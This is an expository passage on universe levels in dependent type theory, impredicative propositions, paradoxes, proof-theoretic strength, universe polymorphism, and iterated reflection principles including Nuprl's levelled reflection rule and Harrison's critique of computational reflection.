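With type-in-type, one could apply the identity function to its own type and then to itself. With universe levels, idᵢ Idᵢ is an error because idᵢ accepts only elements of Uᵢ. The copy one level up accepts Idᵢ, so idᵢ₊₁ Idᵢ idᵢ has a type, and it computes to idᵢ.

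### The step that fails in Hurkens's proof

Hurkens's proof breaks down at a similar application. Its main type, called H here because U now stands for universes, becomes

H := ΠX:Uᵢ. (℘℘X → X) → ℘℘X,

where ℘X is X → Prop. Let Prop be U₀ for now, and let i be at least 1. Everything after the quantifier is then at level i, and H is at level i + 1.

The map τ : ℘℘H → H still type-checks. It builds an element of H, which is a function that takes a type X in Uᵢ. The other map, σ, sends x to x H τ, which applies x to H. But x can only be applied to types in Uᵢ, and H is in Uᵢ₊₁. So σ has no type, and the proof fails before its first lemma.

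Moving the definition up a level does not help. Let H′ be the same type with Uᵢ₊₁ in place of Uᵢ. An element x of H′ can be applied to H, so λx:H′. x H τ is a well-typed function from H′ to ℘℘H. But the proof needs to apply σ to τS, and τS is in H. Restricting an element of H′ to types in Uᵢ gives an element of H. The proof would need a map in the other direction, from functions defined on Uᵢ to functions defined on all of Uᵢ₊₁.

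A second obstacle is that the collection of all inductive subsets, which the proof also uses, cannot be defined either. A subset p is inductive if a certain condition holds for every x in H. This statement quantifies over H, so it is a type at level i + 1 or higher and is not in U₀. Many proof assistants deliberately remove this second obstacle and rely on the first.

### An impredicative universe of propositions

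Rocq and Lean have a universe Prop of propositions with its own Π rule:

- If B : Prop whenever x : A, then Πx:A. B : Prop, whatever the level of A.

A statement about every type in U₅ is then still an element of Prop. The type ΠP:Prop. P → P, which quantifies over Prop itself, is also an element of Prop, so the identity function on propositions can take its own type as an input. With this rule, "p is inductive" is a proposition again.

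This is very convenient. For example, Russell's trouble with real numbers does not arise if a real is a function from the rationals to Prop. The least upper bound of a set of reals is their union. The definition of the union quantifies over reals, but it still gives a proposition for each rational.

Harper and Pollack's *Type checking with universes* (1991) gives the full rules of the Generalized Calculus of Constructions, a system of this kind in which Prop is an element of U₀ and the levels continue above U₀. Zhaohui Luo proved that every well-typed program in the system terminates, so the system has no proof of ⊥. It has a counterpart of (△, ∗), one of the two rules that λU adds to higher-order logic, but not of the other, (△, □), which Hurkens's type needs.

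The margin is narrow. Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.Hurkens* collects additions that would bring the contradiction back. The most important is a proposition that encodes all propositions. Suppose that B is in Prop, and that there are functions

code : Prop → B  and  decode : B → Prop

such that decode (code A) and A imply each other for every proposition A. Then B can serve as the small universe in Hurkens's proof and Prop as the large one, and every proposition has a proof.

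This explains why these systems restrict users from recovering x from a proof of "there is an x in A such that φ", even though such a proof is a pair whose first part is x. Suppose Prop allowed users to take apart pairs whose first part is a proposition. Let B be the proposition "there is a proposition P such that ⊤", where ⊤ is trivially true. Then code would send P to the pair of P and the trivial proof, and decode would return the first part of the pair. Harper and Pollack give this incompatibility as a reason for having levels above Prop. Pairs that can be taken apart, which mathematicians need for structures such as groups, have to be in the predicative universes.

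Excluded middle can also supply an encoding. Rocq has a universe of data types called Set, which a user can choose to make impredicative. If every type in Set either had an element or provably had none, and a program could compute which, one could map each type to "true" or "false". The type of truth values is itself in Set and its two elements are provably different, so this type would encode all of Set. According to the library, combining this form of excluded middle with an impredicative Set is inconsistent. In Prop, excluded middle only implies that any two proofs of a proposition are equal, as described earlier, because nothing in Prop forces two proofs to be different.

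The library also rules out two ways of merging levels. Prop cannot contain a faithful copy of the universe above it, meaning there are no functions down, from that universe to Prop, and up, from Prop back to that universe, such that up (down A) = A for every A. Nor can a universe equal one of its own elements, since assuming such an equation as a hypothesis leads to a contradiction. In particular, Prop and a universe above it are provably different.

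### What the levels add in strength

Levels were a way to keep the theory consistent, but they also let it prove more. Proof theorists use ordinals to measure a theory's strength. The proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory is the least upper bound of the lengths of the computable orderings that the theory can prove well-founded. For Peano arithmetic, this is ε₀, the smallest ordinal γ with ω^γ = γ.

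To define larger ordinals, let φ(0, α) = ω^α, and for β > 0 let φ(β, 0), φ(β, 1), … list in increasing order the ordinals γ such that φ(δ, γ) = γ for every δ < β. Then φ(1, 0) is ε₀, and Γ₀ is the smallest γ for which φ(γ, 0) = γ. Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently proposed Γ₀ in the 1960s as the limit of predicative reasoning.

Martin-Löf's theory with the whole sequence of universes, but without a type of well-founded trees, has exactly this strength. Adams and Luo report that Peter Hancock conjectured this result and that Peter Aczel and Feferman proved it independently.

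The excluded types are called W-types. An element of Wx:A. B is a tree in which each node has a label a in A and one branch for each element of B[x := a]. The type Tree from Coquand's paradox is a W-type in which A is a universe.

Adams and Luo cite a proof by Anton Setzer (1993) that the theory with W-types and only one universe has an ordinal much larger than Γ₀. The number of levels therefore matters less than what each level contains. Adams and Luo add that anyone who accepts Feferman and Schütte's limit has to regard W-types as impredicative, although the universes are still predicative.

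The gain matters to an agent that wants to trust a theory. Setzer (2005) explains in *Universes in Type Theory Part II* that proof theorists reduce the consistency of a theory to the claim that a certain notation system for ordinals is well-founded. A type theory that can prove this claim therefore proves the other theory consistent. It does not prove its own consistency this way, because it cannot prove that a notation system for its own ordinal is well-founded.

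### Universes and inaccessible cardinals

In a set-theoretic model, each type is a set, and Πx:A. B is the set of all functions f on A such that f(x) is in B for each x. A universe must then be a set of sets closed under this operation.

Yang, Guilloud and Kunčak (2026), in *Are Dependent Types in Set Theory Feasible?*, carried this out in Lisa, a proof assistant based on set theory. They used Grothendieck universes. A set U is a Grothendieck universe if:

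- every element of an element of U is in U;
- U contains {y, z}, the union of y and the power set of y whenever it contains y and z;
- if A is in U, and a function sends each element of A to an element of U, then the set of all its values is in U.

To show that U is closed under Π, we collect the sets B for all x in A, take their union, form the set of all pairs of an element of A and an element of the union, and take its power set. Every function in Πx:A. B is an element of this power set. Yang and colleagues also recover the rule that the level of Πx:A. B is the maximum of the levels of A and B.

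The sizes of these universes are inaccessible cardinals. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if

- whenever a set has fewer than κ elements, so does its power set; and
- the union of fewer than κ sets, each with fewer than κ elements, has fewer than κ elements.

Countable infinity has both properties, since no finite number of these operations on finite sets produces an infinite set. Similarly, these operations cannot reach an inaccessible cardinal κ from smaller infinite sets. Starting with the empty set and taking power sets κ times, with unions at limit stages, gives a set V(κ) that is a Grothendieck universe. Every Grothendieck universe that contains ℕ has this form.

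V(κ) also satisfies all the axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory. So if ZFC could prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, it could prove that it has a model and is therefore consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out if ZFC is consistent. Yang and colleagues therefore add Tarski's axiom, which states that every set belongs to some Grothendieck universe. This lets them define a sequence of universes, each an element of the next. Model polymorphism, a verification method from 2015, also uses nested models of this kind.

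Such a model proves type theory consistent, but only to someone who already accepts more than ZFC. This is far more than Martin-Löf's own theory needs, because Γ₀ is a countable ordinal, far smaller than any inaccessible cardinal. Proof theorists get a closer match from countable analogues of these cardinals, in which suitably definable functions replace arbitrary ones. According to Setzer, the theory with W-types and one universe has the strength of Kripke–Platek set theory, a weak set theory without power sets, plus one "recursively inaccessible" ordinal and finitely many "admissible" ordinals above it.

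### Universes beyond the sequence

A universe can be made to contain more, instead of adding another on top. For every family of types in it, Erik Palmgren's superuniverse has a universe containing that family, where a family is a type together with a type for each of its elements. A superuniverse V contains an ordinary universe U₀, so it also contains a universe U₁ that has U₀ as an element, then U₂, and so on. This sequence is a family indexed by ℕ, so V also contains a universe that has every Uₙ as an element, and the process continues from there.

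Setzer's Mahlo universe V generalises this from families to functions. For every function f that turns families in V into families in V, V contains a smaller universe closed under f. If f sends each family to a universe containing it, the smaller universe is a superuniverse. If f instead sends each family to a superuniverse containing it, the smaller universe is closed under forming superuniverses.

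| Universe V | What V contains besides the usual types | Ordinal added to Kripke–Platek set theory |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary universe | nothing | recursively inaccessible |
| superuniverse | a universe around each family in V | recursively hyperinaccessible |
| Mahlo universe | for each function f on families in V, a universe closed under f | recursively Mahlo |

Setzer explains why the same approach fails for functions F that take such an f as input. Suppose U is a universe inside V. To say that U is closed under F, one would have to apply F to functions f defined on families in U. But F accepts only functions defined on all families in V, and f cannot in general be extended to all of them.

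Setzer's Π₃-reflecting universe avoids such F. It sorts Mahlo universes by degree. A hyper-Mahlo universe contains, for each f, a Mahlo universe closed under f, and higher degrees repeat this step. The degrees are well-founded trees built from V's types, so V gains new degrees as it gains new types. This construction gives the autonomous Mahlo universe, an intermediate stage. The Π₃-reflecting universe goes further, and Setzer conjectured that its strength corresponds to a Π₃-reflecting ordinal. In 2005 he had outlined a model that gives the upper bound but had only sketched the proof of the lower bound.

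Setzer calls these theories predicatively justified, although they go far beyond Γ₀, which followers of Feferman and Schütte take as the limit of predicativity. None of these universes contains itself.

### Leaving the levels out

The rules make every definition specific to a level. A library needs id₀ for the types in U₀, id₁ for those in U₁, and so on, although these definitions differ only in their level. Type theorists once expected that only the first few levels would matter in practice, and that users could copy definitions by hand. But Bezem and colleagues point out that the number of copies also grows with the number of types a definition takes as inputs, sometimes exponentially.

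Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had met this problem in *Principia Mathematica* and left the levels out, a convention they called typical ambiguity. A proof without levels is correct if the levels can be filled in. Gérard Huet proposed in 1987 that a type checker could fill them in, and Harper and Pollack worked out the method in detail. The user writes Type with no level. The checker puts a fresh level variable in each place and collects constraints of the forms α ≥ β and α > β. It postpones choosing numbers because several choices are often possible. For example, if a function accepts elements of U₂, its argument may be in U₀, U₁ or U₂.

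In the expression id Id id, the identity function receives its own type and then itself. Suppose each occurrence may have its own level. Let the id on the left accept elements of U(α), let Id quantify over U(β), and let γ be the level of Id.

1. Id quantifies over U(β), so γ > β.
2. The id on the left has to accept Id, so α ≥ γ.
3. The id on the right has to be an element of Id, so its level is β as well.

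The solution β = 0, α = γ = 1 gives id₁ Id₀ id₀. If id instead has one fixed level wherever it occurs, then α = β, and the constraints form a cycle, γ > β = α ≥ γ. No numbers satisfy this, so the checker rejects the expression.

In general, a finite set of such constraints between variables has a solution exactly when no cycle contains a strict inequality. If there is no such cycle, one can set each variable to the largest number of strict inequalities on any path leading down from it.

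Girard's paradox produces a cycle of the same kind. The type W of well-founded orders on types in U(α) is itself in some U(β), with β > α, but the proof needs α ≥ β to make W an element of itself. Shulman (2012), in *Universe Polymorphism and Typical Ambiguity*, notes that a user can write down the whole Burali-Forti argument without levels, and only the consistency check rejects it. He adds that many sentences that sound paradoxical are fine. For example, "The ordinal numbers form a set, which is itself an ordinal number" is true if the second "ordinal number" is one level up.

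When Shulman wrote, Rocq (then Coq) could infer levels but gave each definition the same level at every use, as in the rejected example. Harper and Pollack had already shown how to let a definition's level vary between uses, and Matthieu Sozeau was then adding this to Rocq. Herbelin's *Type Inference with Algebraic Universes in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* refines the checking algorithm to keep the set of constraints small by including only universes that already occur in the term.

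Inferred levels cause trouble in large developments. Bezem and colleagues give an example in which a proof of A → B in one file and a proof of B → C in another do not combine into a proof of A → C. This can happen if one file requires α < β and the other requires β ≤ α. Each file passes the check alone, but importing both creates a cycle. Checking the constraints can also be slow, and it is hard to explain to a user which of several hundred invisible levels conflict.

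Another drawback of a numerical solution is that it fixes the levels permanently. *Sharing proofs with predicative theories through universe-polymorphic elaboration* (2023) solves the constraints with expressions instead of numbers. Any variables left in the solution become parameters of the finished definition, so later users can choose their values.

### Levels as variables and as data

The alternative is to make the level a visible parameter. Bezem and colleagues build level expressions from variables with two operations: l⁺, the next level after l, and l ∨ m, the larger of l and m. The identity function then has one definition for every level α:

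id := ⟨α⟩ λA:U(α). λx:A. x.

In their system, definitions can also carry constraints on levels. Suppose A, B and C are at levels l, m and n, and a definition states that A × B and C × A are equal. Without cumulativity, both sides have to be at the same level, so l ∨ m = n ∨ l. This holds if m = n, or if l is at least as large as both m and n. No single choice of level expressions covers all the cases, so without constraints one would need several versions of the definition. With constraints, one can write a single definition and attach the condition l ∨ m = n ∨ l to it.

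The checker must reject constraints that imply l < l for some level l, and it can test for this in polynomial time. A definition in this system with no quantifiers over levels inside it can be interpreted in the plain sequence of universes, because replacing each level variable with a number gives an ordinary definition.

Agda also has a type of levels, so programs can store and compute levels. Chan and Weirich give the example of a function that takes a list of types at various levels and returns the highest of those levels. The type of tuples with one component for each entry in the list belongs to the universe at that level.

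Kovács gave a general proof that such systems are consistent. His levels can come from any set with a well-founded transitive relation <, so they may continue past the natural numbers to ω, ω + 1 and beyond. The proof interprets the universe at level i as a collection of codes for types, with a code for ⊥, for each Π type built from codes already present, and for each universe at a level j < i. This defines each universe in terms of lower ones, so it works only if the levels have no infinite descent. Type-in-type would require a level with i < i, which would allow an infinite descent. The interpretation would turn a proof of ⊥ in the system into an element of the empty type in the theory where Kovács does the construction. That theory needs only two universes, but it also has induction-recursion, a strong principle for defining a collection of codes and their meanings at the same time.

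Chan and Weirich put the constraints into the types of the levels. Their type Level< ℓ contains the levels below ℓ, and U(k) is an element of U(ℓ) whenever k : Level< ℓ. Every level variable must have a bound, and a variable may not occur in its own type, so it cannot be declared below itself. They proved in Lean that the system is consistent and that computation preserves types.

Chan and Weirich say that the system of Bezem and colleagues lacks this preservation property. One proposed repair would let users assume α < α, but type-in-type would then hold, and programs might loop.

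Chan and Weirich left open whether all computations in their system terminate. A type checker also has to work under false hypotheses. A hypothesis x : ⊥ gives an element of every type, so it might give a level that is below itself, and with it a universe that contains itself. This does not threaten consistency, since the hypothesis is already false, but the checker could run forever. Chan and Weirich found that this does happen in a version without type annotations. The annotations in the actual system block the derivation that causes it, but the two could not yet show that the annotations block every other such derivation.

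Proof assistants have adopted different parts of this. The table follows Chan and Weirich's comparison.

| System | Where levels can vary | Operations and constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, F* | in top-level definitions | next level and maximum; no constraints |
| Rocq | in top-level definitions | equalities and inequalities between levels; no operations |
| Agda | anywhere, as elements of a type | next level and maximum; no constraints |
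| Chan and Weirich | anywhere, as elements of a type | an upper bound on every level; no operations |

### Quantifying over every level

A definition that works at every level seems to avoid the restrictions that levels impose. The function id above accepts every type in every universe, including its own types Id₀, Id₁ and so on, which is close to what type-in-type allowed.

In Lean and Rocq, where levels vary only in top-level definitions, id is a template and has no single type that a program could pass around. Each use picks a level and gets an ordinary function. Chan and Weirich quote an argument by Favonia, Angiuli and Mullanix that this adds no risk of inconsistency. A proof is finite and mentions finitely many universes, so one could replace the template with finitely many copies. (The argument does not cover recursive definitions that change the level at each call, such as a function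 that takes n and returns Uₙ.)

In Agda and in the systems of Kovács and of Chan and Weirich, the quantifier over levels is part of an ordinary type:

Id := Πi:Level< ω. ΠA:U(i). A → A.

Id quantifies over Uₙ for every finite n, so it cannot be in any Uₙ and is instead at level ω. Applying id to Id would require a level i < ω with Id in U(i), and there is none. If ω is the last level, as in one of Kovács's examples, then Id belongs to no universe.

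Levels can continue past ω. With a level ω + 1, one can write an identity function that accepts Id. But this function's own type quantifies over the universe at level ω, so that type is at level ω + 1 and the function cannot take it as an argument. Agda's levels once ended just after ω, and Kovács reported that the next version would extend them to ω·2.

The same holds for any bound j in place of ω. A function that works at every level below j has a type at level j or higher, so it does not accept its own type.

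## Proof systems that trust their own proofs one level at a time (1939 to 2003)

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), more than thirty years before Martin-Löf introduced universes, Alan Turing studied sequences of theories in which each theory has an axiom that the earlier ones are reliable. He presented them as a way around Gödel's theorems. PA cannot prove Con(PA), but a mathematician who accepts PA can add Con(PA) as a new axiom. The enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the mathematician adds that too, and so on. Half a century later, the designers of Nuprl, a proof assistant with universe levels, used a similar arrangement to let their system rely on its own proofs.

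### Adding reflection principles step by step

Con(PA) is a weak statement of trust in PA. Turing also considered the local reflection principle, and in 1962 Solomon Feferman used the uniform reflection principle, the closest that the language of arithmetic comes to expressing "everything this theory proves is true". The construction below follows *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024).

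- T(0) is PA.
- T(α + 1) is T(α) together with the uniform reflection principle for T(α).
- If λ is a limit ordinal, such as ω, then T(λ) has all the axioms of the theories T(α) with α < λ.

Kreisel and Lévy showed in 1968 that even the first step has the same effect as adding induction along the ordinals up to ε₀, the assumption Gerhard Gentzen had needed to prove PA consistent. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, reports this result and gives an example of a theory that such a step makes inconsistent. Let S be PA with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA). By Gödel's theorem, S is consistent if PA is. But Con(S) implies Con(PA), which S contradicts, so adding Con(S) to S makes it inconsistent.

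An axiom of T(ω + 1) refers to provability in T(ω), and writing this in arithmetic requires choosing a program that lists the axioms of T(ω). Two programs may produce the same list even though PA cannot prove that they do. For larger ordinals, the program has to work from a computable presentation of the ordinals. The theorems of T(α) therefore depend on both α and how it is presented.

### Why the completeness theorems find no truths

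Many open questions in mathematics have the form "for every n, P(n)", where a computer can check P(n) for any given n. Fermat's Last Theorem, still unproved when Turing was writing, has this form. Turing proved that for every true sentence of this form, there is a presentation of ω + 1 for which T(ω + 1) proves the sentence, even if each step adds only a consistency statement.

Unfortunately, the result comes entirely from the choice of program, not from the consistency statements, as Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. Simplified, the trick is as follows.

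1. Write a program that lists the axioms of T(ω) and also checks P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. If it ever finds that P(n) is false, it adds 0 = 1 to the list.
2. If P(n) holds for every n, this never happens, and the program lists exactly the axioms of T(ω).
3. T(ω + 1), written with this program, has an axiom that the listed theory is consistent.
4. PA proves that if P(n) is false for some n, the list contains 0 = 1. So T(ω + 1) proves that P(n) holds for every n.

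To know that this program describes T(ω) and not an inconsistent theory, one must already know that P(n) holds for every n. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem was "of no value".

He also conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every true sentence of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has. Feferman refuted this, but showed that it holds for uniform reflection. His proof was very difficult. Pakhomov and colleagues found a simpler one:

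1. From any sentence φ, construct a computable ordering L that is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true.
2. Repeat uniform reflection along L, with one further step at the end. The resulting theory proves the principle of induction along L.
3. PA with induction along L proves φ.

The orderings can be short. If φ begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating groups of quantifiers, an ordering of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough. For example, a true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, …" needs only ω + 1 steps. Pakhomov and colleagues consider these bounds a negative result, because they mean the number of steps does not measure how hard a sentence is to prove.

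The three steps also work when φ is false, but then L has an infinite descent and the final theory proves a false sentence. An agent that strengthened its theory this way would first have to know that L is a well-ordering, which amounts to knowing φ.

*Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) describes a partial remedy that Turing suggested, which is to allow only a few carefully selected presentations of ordinals. With the standard presentations that logicians use, the number of steps does reflect the strength of a theory. But Walsh points out that nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" presentation. This matters because Georg Kreisel showed that, for any reasonable theory, induction along a sufficiently contrived presentation of ω itself proves the theory consistent. Nuprl's designers needed only finite levels, where this difficulty does not arise.

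### Nuprl's reflection rule

Robert Constable and his group at Cornell University built Nuprl on an extension of Martin-Löf's type theory. It has well over a hundred primitive rules and stores every proof in full, so long routine proofs use a lot of time and memory. The group wanted to replace such a proof with an argument that the proof exists. This takes a reflection rule:

from a proof of □φ, conclude φ.

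Barzilay's *Quotation and Reflection in Nuprl and Scheme* compares this link to `eval`, a function in the programming language Scheme that takes a representation of a program and runs the program. Without it, a system could describe its own proofs but could not use those descriptions to prove anything else.

Suppose a user has to prove many equations whose two sides are sums of the same terms, such as ((a + b) + c) + d = (d + b) + (a + c). In a proof from primitive rules, the user moves the terms into place one at a time with the associative and commutative laws. With reflection, the user proceeds as follows.

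1. Write a program `same`, which takes the code of such an equation and returns "true" if every term occurs equally often on both sides.
2. Prove, once, that if `same` returns "true" for the code of an equation, then □ holds of that equation. The proof is by induction on the length of the sums and describes how to rearrange them.
3. For the equation at hand, run `same`. It returns "true", so □(((a + b) + c) + d = (d + b) + (a + c)).
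4. Apply the reflection rule to get the equation itself.

Nobody has to write down the rearrangement, and for a longer equation only step 3 takes more time.

A complication arises if □ is to cover all of Nuprl's proofs, including those that use the reflection rule. Harrison shows that this makes the system inconsistent. Any proof of □φ extends to a proof of φ by one more use of the rule, and the system can prove this fact about itself:

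□□φ → □φ.

This has the form □χ → χ, with □φ as χ, so the system proves □φ by Löb's theorem. Applying the rule once gives φ. Since φ could be any sentence, the system proves everything.

Allen, Constable and colleagues (1990), in *The semantics of reflected proof*, defined a single type of proofs that may mention proofs of that same type. According to Harrison, they avoided the contradiction by giving each use of the rule a natural number, its reflection level. Let □ᵢφ mean that φ has a proof in which every use of the rule has a level below i. The rule at level i is then:

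from a proof of □ᵢφ, conclude φ.

In the example, the proofs described in step 2 use only primitive rules, so □₀ is enough and step 4 uses the reflection rule at level 0. Suppose the user then writes a program that simplifies longer formulas, and the proofs it stands for use `same` and reflection to rearrange sums. Those proofs contain the reflection rule at level 0, so the theorem about the new program involves □₁, and applying that theorem requires the reflection rule at level 1.

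With levels, the fact that the system can prove about its own rule becomes

□₁□₀φ → □₁φ.

Applying Löb's theorem to □₁ would require □₀φ on the right-hand side, but the right-hand side has □₁φ. The index has gone up by one, as it does when a type that quantifies over Uᵢ is placed in Uᵢ₊₁.

Todd Knoblock and Constable had proposed in 1986 a separate logic for every level, with a reflection rule connecting each logic to the one below. Harrison called this rather complex, since there are infinitely many logics, and knew of no practical work that used it.

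### A rule and an axiom

Allen and colleagues showed that the levelled rule does not let Nuprl prove anything new, because every proof reduces to one that uses only primitive rules. A constructive proof that φ has a proof is also a program that computes one, which suggests a way to do the reduction. It could take a use of the rule at level i whose premise does not itself depend on the rule, run the premise as a program, and replace that use with the proof it returns. Each replacement removes one use at level i and adds only finitely many, all at lower levels, so the process ends.

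The axiom □φ → φ is very different from the rule, although they look similar. When φ is ⊥, the axiom is Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove. The rule applies to ⊥ only if T proves □⊥, which never happens if everything T proves is true. The axiom can also be used in an argument that only supposes □φ, whereas the rule requires a finished proof of □φ.

Harrison states that the rule is harmless if the theory T is 1-consistent, meaning that every sentence it proves of the form "there is an n such that P(n)", with P(n) checkable, is true. The sentence □φ has this form, since it says that some number codes a proof of φ. So if T is 1-consistent and proves □φ, then φ already has a proof in T, and the rule adds nothing. Consistency alone is not enough. The theory S from above, PA with ¬Con(PA), proves □⊥, so the rule would let it prove ⊥.

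Nuprl cannot prove that its own rule is harmless in this sense. Suppose it could prove □₁φ → □₀φ for every φ, meaning that one can always eliminate the rule at level 0. A proof without the rule counts as a proof that may use it, so □₀□₀φ → □₁□₀φ. Combine this with □₁□₀φ → □₁φ and the supposed result, and it follows that

□₀□₀φ → □₀φ.

Löb's theorem then applies as before, and every sentence has a proof. So people who study Nuprl from outside know the rule is safe, but there is no proof of this in Nuprl.

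The same distinction appears when propositions are types. Typelab, a system developed at the University of Ulm, has a rule "up" from a proof of A to a statement that A has a proof, and a rule "down" in the opposite direction. Rueß, Pfeifer and von Henke report in *Formalization and Reasoning in a Reflective Architecture* that, for a core part of the system, these rules are a conservative extension: they add no new theorems in the original language. They also note that neither rule can be a function within the language. A function "down" would have type □A → A and would accept a variable, which stands for a proof that has only been assumed. Löb's theorem excludes such a self-interpreter.

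The rule is less useful to the agent with a successor than the axiom would be, because the agent has to approve the successor in advance, which requires uniform reflection. The rule would help only later, one action at a time, once the agent had a proof that a particular conclusion was provable.

### Defining what the lower levels mean

Universe levels can give a theory the full reflection principle for a part of itself, not just the rule. In the fragment of a type theory that uses only the universes below Uₙ, every type is an element of Uₙ. The fragment's expressions are finite syntax trees, so they form an ordinary data type, Code. In outline, the larger theory can do the following.

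1. Define a function that sends the code of each type in the fragment to the type itself. It sends the code of ℕ to ℕ, the code of Uᵢ to Uᵢ for i < n, and the code of a Π type to the corresponding type of functions. All these results are in Uₙ, so the function has type Code → Uₙ.
2. Define a second function that sends the code of each term to its value.
3. Prove, by induction on derivations, that whenever the fragment derives a : A, the value of a is an element of the type that A stands for.
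4. Conclude that the fragment is consistent, because an element of ⊥ would otherwise exist.

Step 3 implies □A → A for every proposition A in the fragment, where □ means provability in the fragment. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the theory that proves □A → A is stronger than the one □ describes. A theory with one more universe can therefore prove that the levels below are sound.

In 1992, Douglas Howe, a member of the Nuprl group, proposed a slightly modified Nuprl with a function that evaluates codes, so that each universe level could fully describe how expressions at lower levels behave. According to Harrison, Howe could then derive the reflection rule as a theorem instead of adding it to the logic.

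The method cannot cover all levels at once, because the function in step 1 would have to return every Uᵢ, and no universe in the sequence contains them all. Tarski's theorem about truth rules out defining the function any other way. Harrison nevertheless judges that Nuprl's universes come very close to the ideal of a system that can state its own semantics.

Each proof uses only finitely many universes, so it belongs to some fragment of the theory. The theory can use the next universe to prove that fragment sound, but it cannot prove the general statement that all such fragments are sound, because that would imply its own consistency.

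Set theory behaves the same way without any universes. Let □ mean provability from the first N axioms of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. ZF proves □φ → φ for each N and φ. Suppose φ were provable from those axioms but false. Then the N axioms and ¬φ would all be true. By a theorem of Richard Montague and Azriel Lévy, any finite collection of true sentences also holds in some set V(α), where α need not be inaccessible. This V(α) would satisfy ¬φ, but it would also satisfy φ because it satisfies the axioms that prove φ, which is a contradiction.

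These proofs won't convince someone who doubts the universes below Uₙ, because they use all of those universes and Uₙ as well. *Towards a Formally Verified Proof Assistant* (2014) suggests using two different type theories instead, each modelling the other's universes up to level i with its own universes up to level i + 1. The benefit is practical, since a mistake in one system is more likely to be found if the two systems and their implementations have little in common.

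### Harrison's criticism

Harrison distinguishes logical reflection, which makes a theory stronger, from computational reflection, which only makes proofs shorter or faster to check. The example with sums is computational. Supporters argued that large proofs require computational reflection, but Harrison doubted it.

He compared it with the approach of LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues developed in Edinburgh in the 1970s. In such a system, theorems form a protected data type, and only the primitive rules can produce its elements. HOL, the LCF-style system Harrison mainly discusses, has eight of these rules. Users can write any program to combine them. A bug may make the program fail, but it cannot make it produce a false theorem, so nobody has to prove the program correct.

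The usual complaint was that breaking every argument into primitive steps is too slow. Harrison answered that most of the work in automated proof is search. A program may look through millions of possibilities before it finds a proof, but only that proof has to go through the primitive rules. He also pointed out that any method for rearranging sums has to compare two lists of n terms, which takes at least about n log n steps even if the terms can be sorted, and that HOL already had a procedure whose running time grows no faster than that.

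For a harder test, he chose binary decision diagrams, a data structure that hardware designers use to check large logical formulas. It depends on sharing parts of the computer's memory, which is awkward to imitate with rules of inference. His version in HOL was about 40 times slower than an ordinary program. That is a considerable slowdown, but it seldom makes a feasible proof infeasible.

Logicians know of theorems whose proofs are all infeasibly long. For any computable function f, one can write a sentence φ equivalent to "every proof of φ is longer than f(the code number of φ)". If φ had a shorter proof, it would be both provable and false. A finite search through the shorter candidates therefore confirms that none of them proves φ, and this search is itself a proof of φ. *Reflection and Its Application to Mechanized Metareasoning about Programming Languages* (Yu, 2007) cites results that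 reflection can shorten certain proofs by more than an exponential amount. Harrison had asked whether any theorem that mathematicians or engineers care about is like this, and he knew of no example. A system with reflection would also have infeasible theorems.

His other objections concern the programs. A verified procedure is fast only if the machine runs it as ordinary compiled code, but people usually prove theorems about an idealised version of the procedure, in which numbers have no maximum size and memory never runs out. Proving theorems about the code that actually runs would require reasoning about the real programming language, including arrays and pointers, and Harrison thought existing methods were not ready for that.

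In 1995, he could name only one major practical prover that had used reflection, Robert Boyer and J Moore's Nqthm. Its users could add a program that simplifies formulas if they first proved that the simplified formula always has the same value as the original. The prover then installed a compiled version. Boyer and Moore verified one such program, which cancels equal terms in equations, in only a day. They did not need a reflection rule, because Nqthm could define the values of the formulas in question by an ordinary recursive function. Even so, few users used this feature.

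The best reply came in 2005, when Georges Gonthier, with help from Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq. By this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof depends on a computer check of 633 configurations. Gonthier wrote the checking program in Rocq's own language and proved that if it returns "true" for a configuration, the configuration has the required property. By the conversion rule, the statement "the program returns true" has a one-step proof whenever the program computes to "true", so Rocq's checker only has to run the program.

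Gonthier's proof applied computational reflection to an important theorem, and the computation ran inside the logic. Harrison had expected this to be dramatically slower, but by then Rocq could compile such programs before running them. The proof does support Harrison's argument that systems with a rich enough logic can often manipulate formulas and prove the results correct without a new reflection principle, since Gonthier needed neither the rule nor □.

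### Quotation in Nuprl, second version

The first version of reflection in Nuprl was impractical for a different reason. Yu writes that much of the effort went into rebuilding the core of the prover within its own theory, and the copy was hard to relate to the original. The codes that represented expressions were much larger than the expressions themselves, and codes of codes were larger still.

*Practical Reflection in Nuprl* (Barzilay, Allen and Constable, 2003) replaced this copy with access to the prover's own representation of terms. The programming language Lisp does something similar with a quotation operator, which tells the computer to treat a piece of program as data. But Nuprl lets users replace any expression with an equal one, which conflicts with quotation. The numbers 2·2 and 4 are equal, but the expressions "2·2" and "4" are different because only the first has a multiplication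 sign.

Their solution was to quote each operator separately. Every operator has a shifted version, which builds an expression instead of computing a value. If ⌜·⌝ is shifted multiplication, then ⌜2⌝ ⌜·⌝ ⌜2⌝ is the expression "2·2", and no rule turns it into ⌜4⌝. Users can shift an operator again to describe expressions about expressions. Nuprl showed the levels of quotation in different colours.

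Variables need more care. The quotation of λx. x is ⌜λ⌝x. x, where the variable stays as it is, and this lets Nuprl's existing rules for renaming and substitution apply to quoted expressions as well. But it also allows terms such as

⌜λ⌝x. (if x is ⌜1⌝ then ⌜1⌝ else ⌜2⌝),

which inspects the expression put in place of x and is not the quotation of any program. The system needs an extra condition to exclude these "exotic" terms.

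As a test, Barzilay and colleagues used the new system to prove Tarski's theorem that truth is not definable. The formal proof followed, step by step, a proof written on paper almost two years before the tools existed. They had not yet found an induction principle for quoted expressions with variables. Yu later supplied one in MetaPRL, a related system, by giving every expression a second representation in which numbers replace variable names. MetaPRL generates the principle automatically for any theory that a user chooses to reflect.

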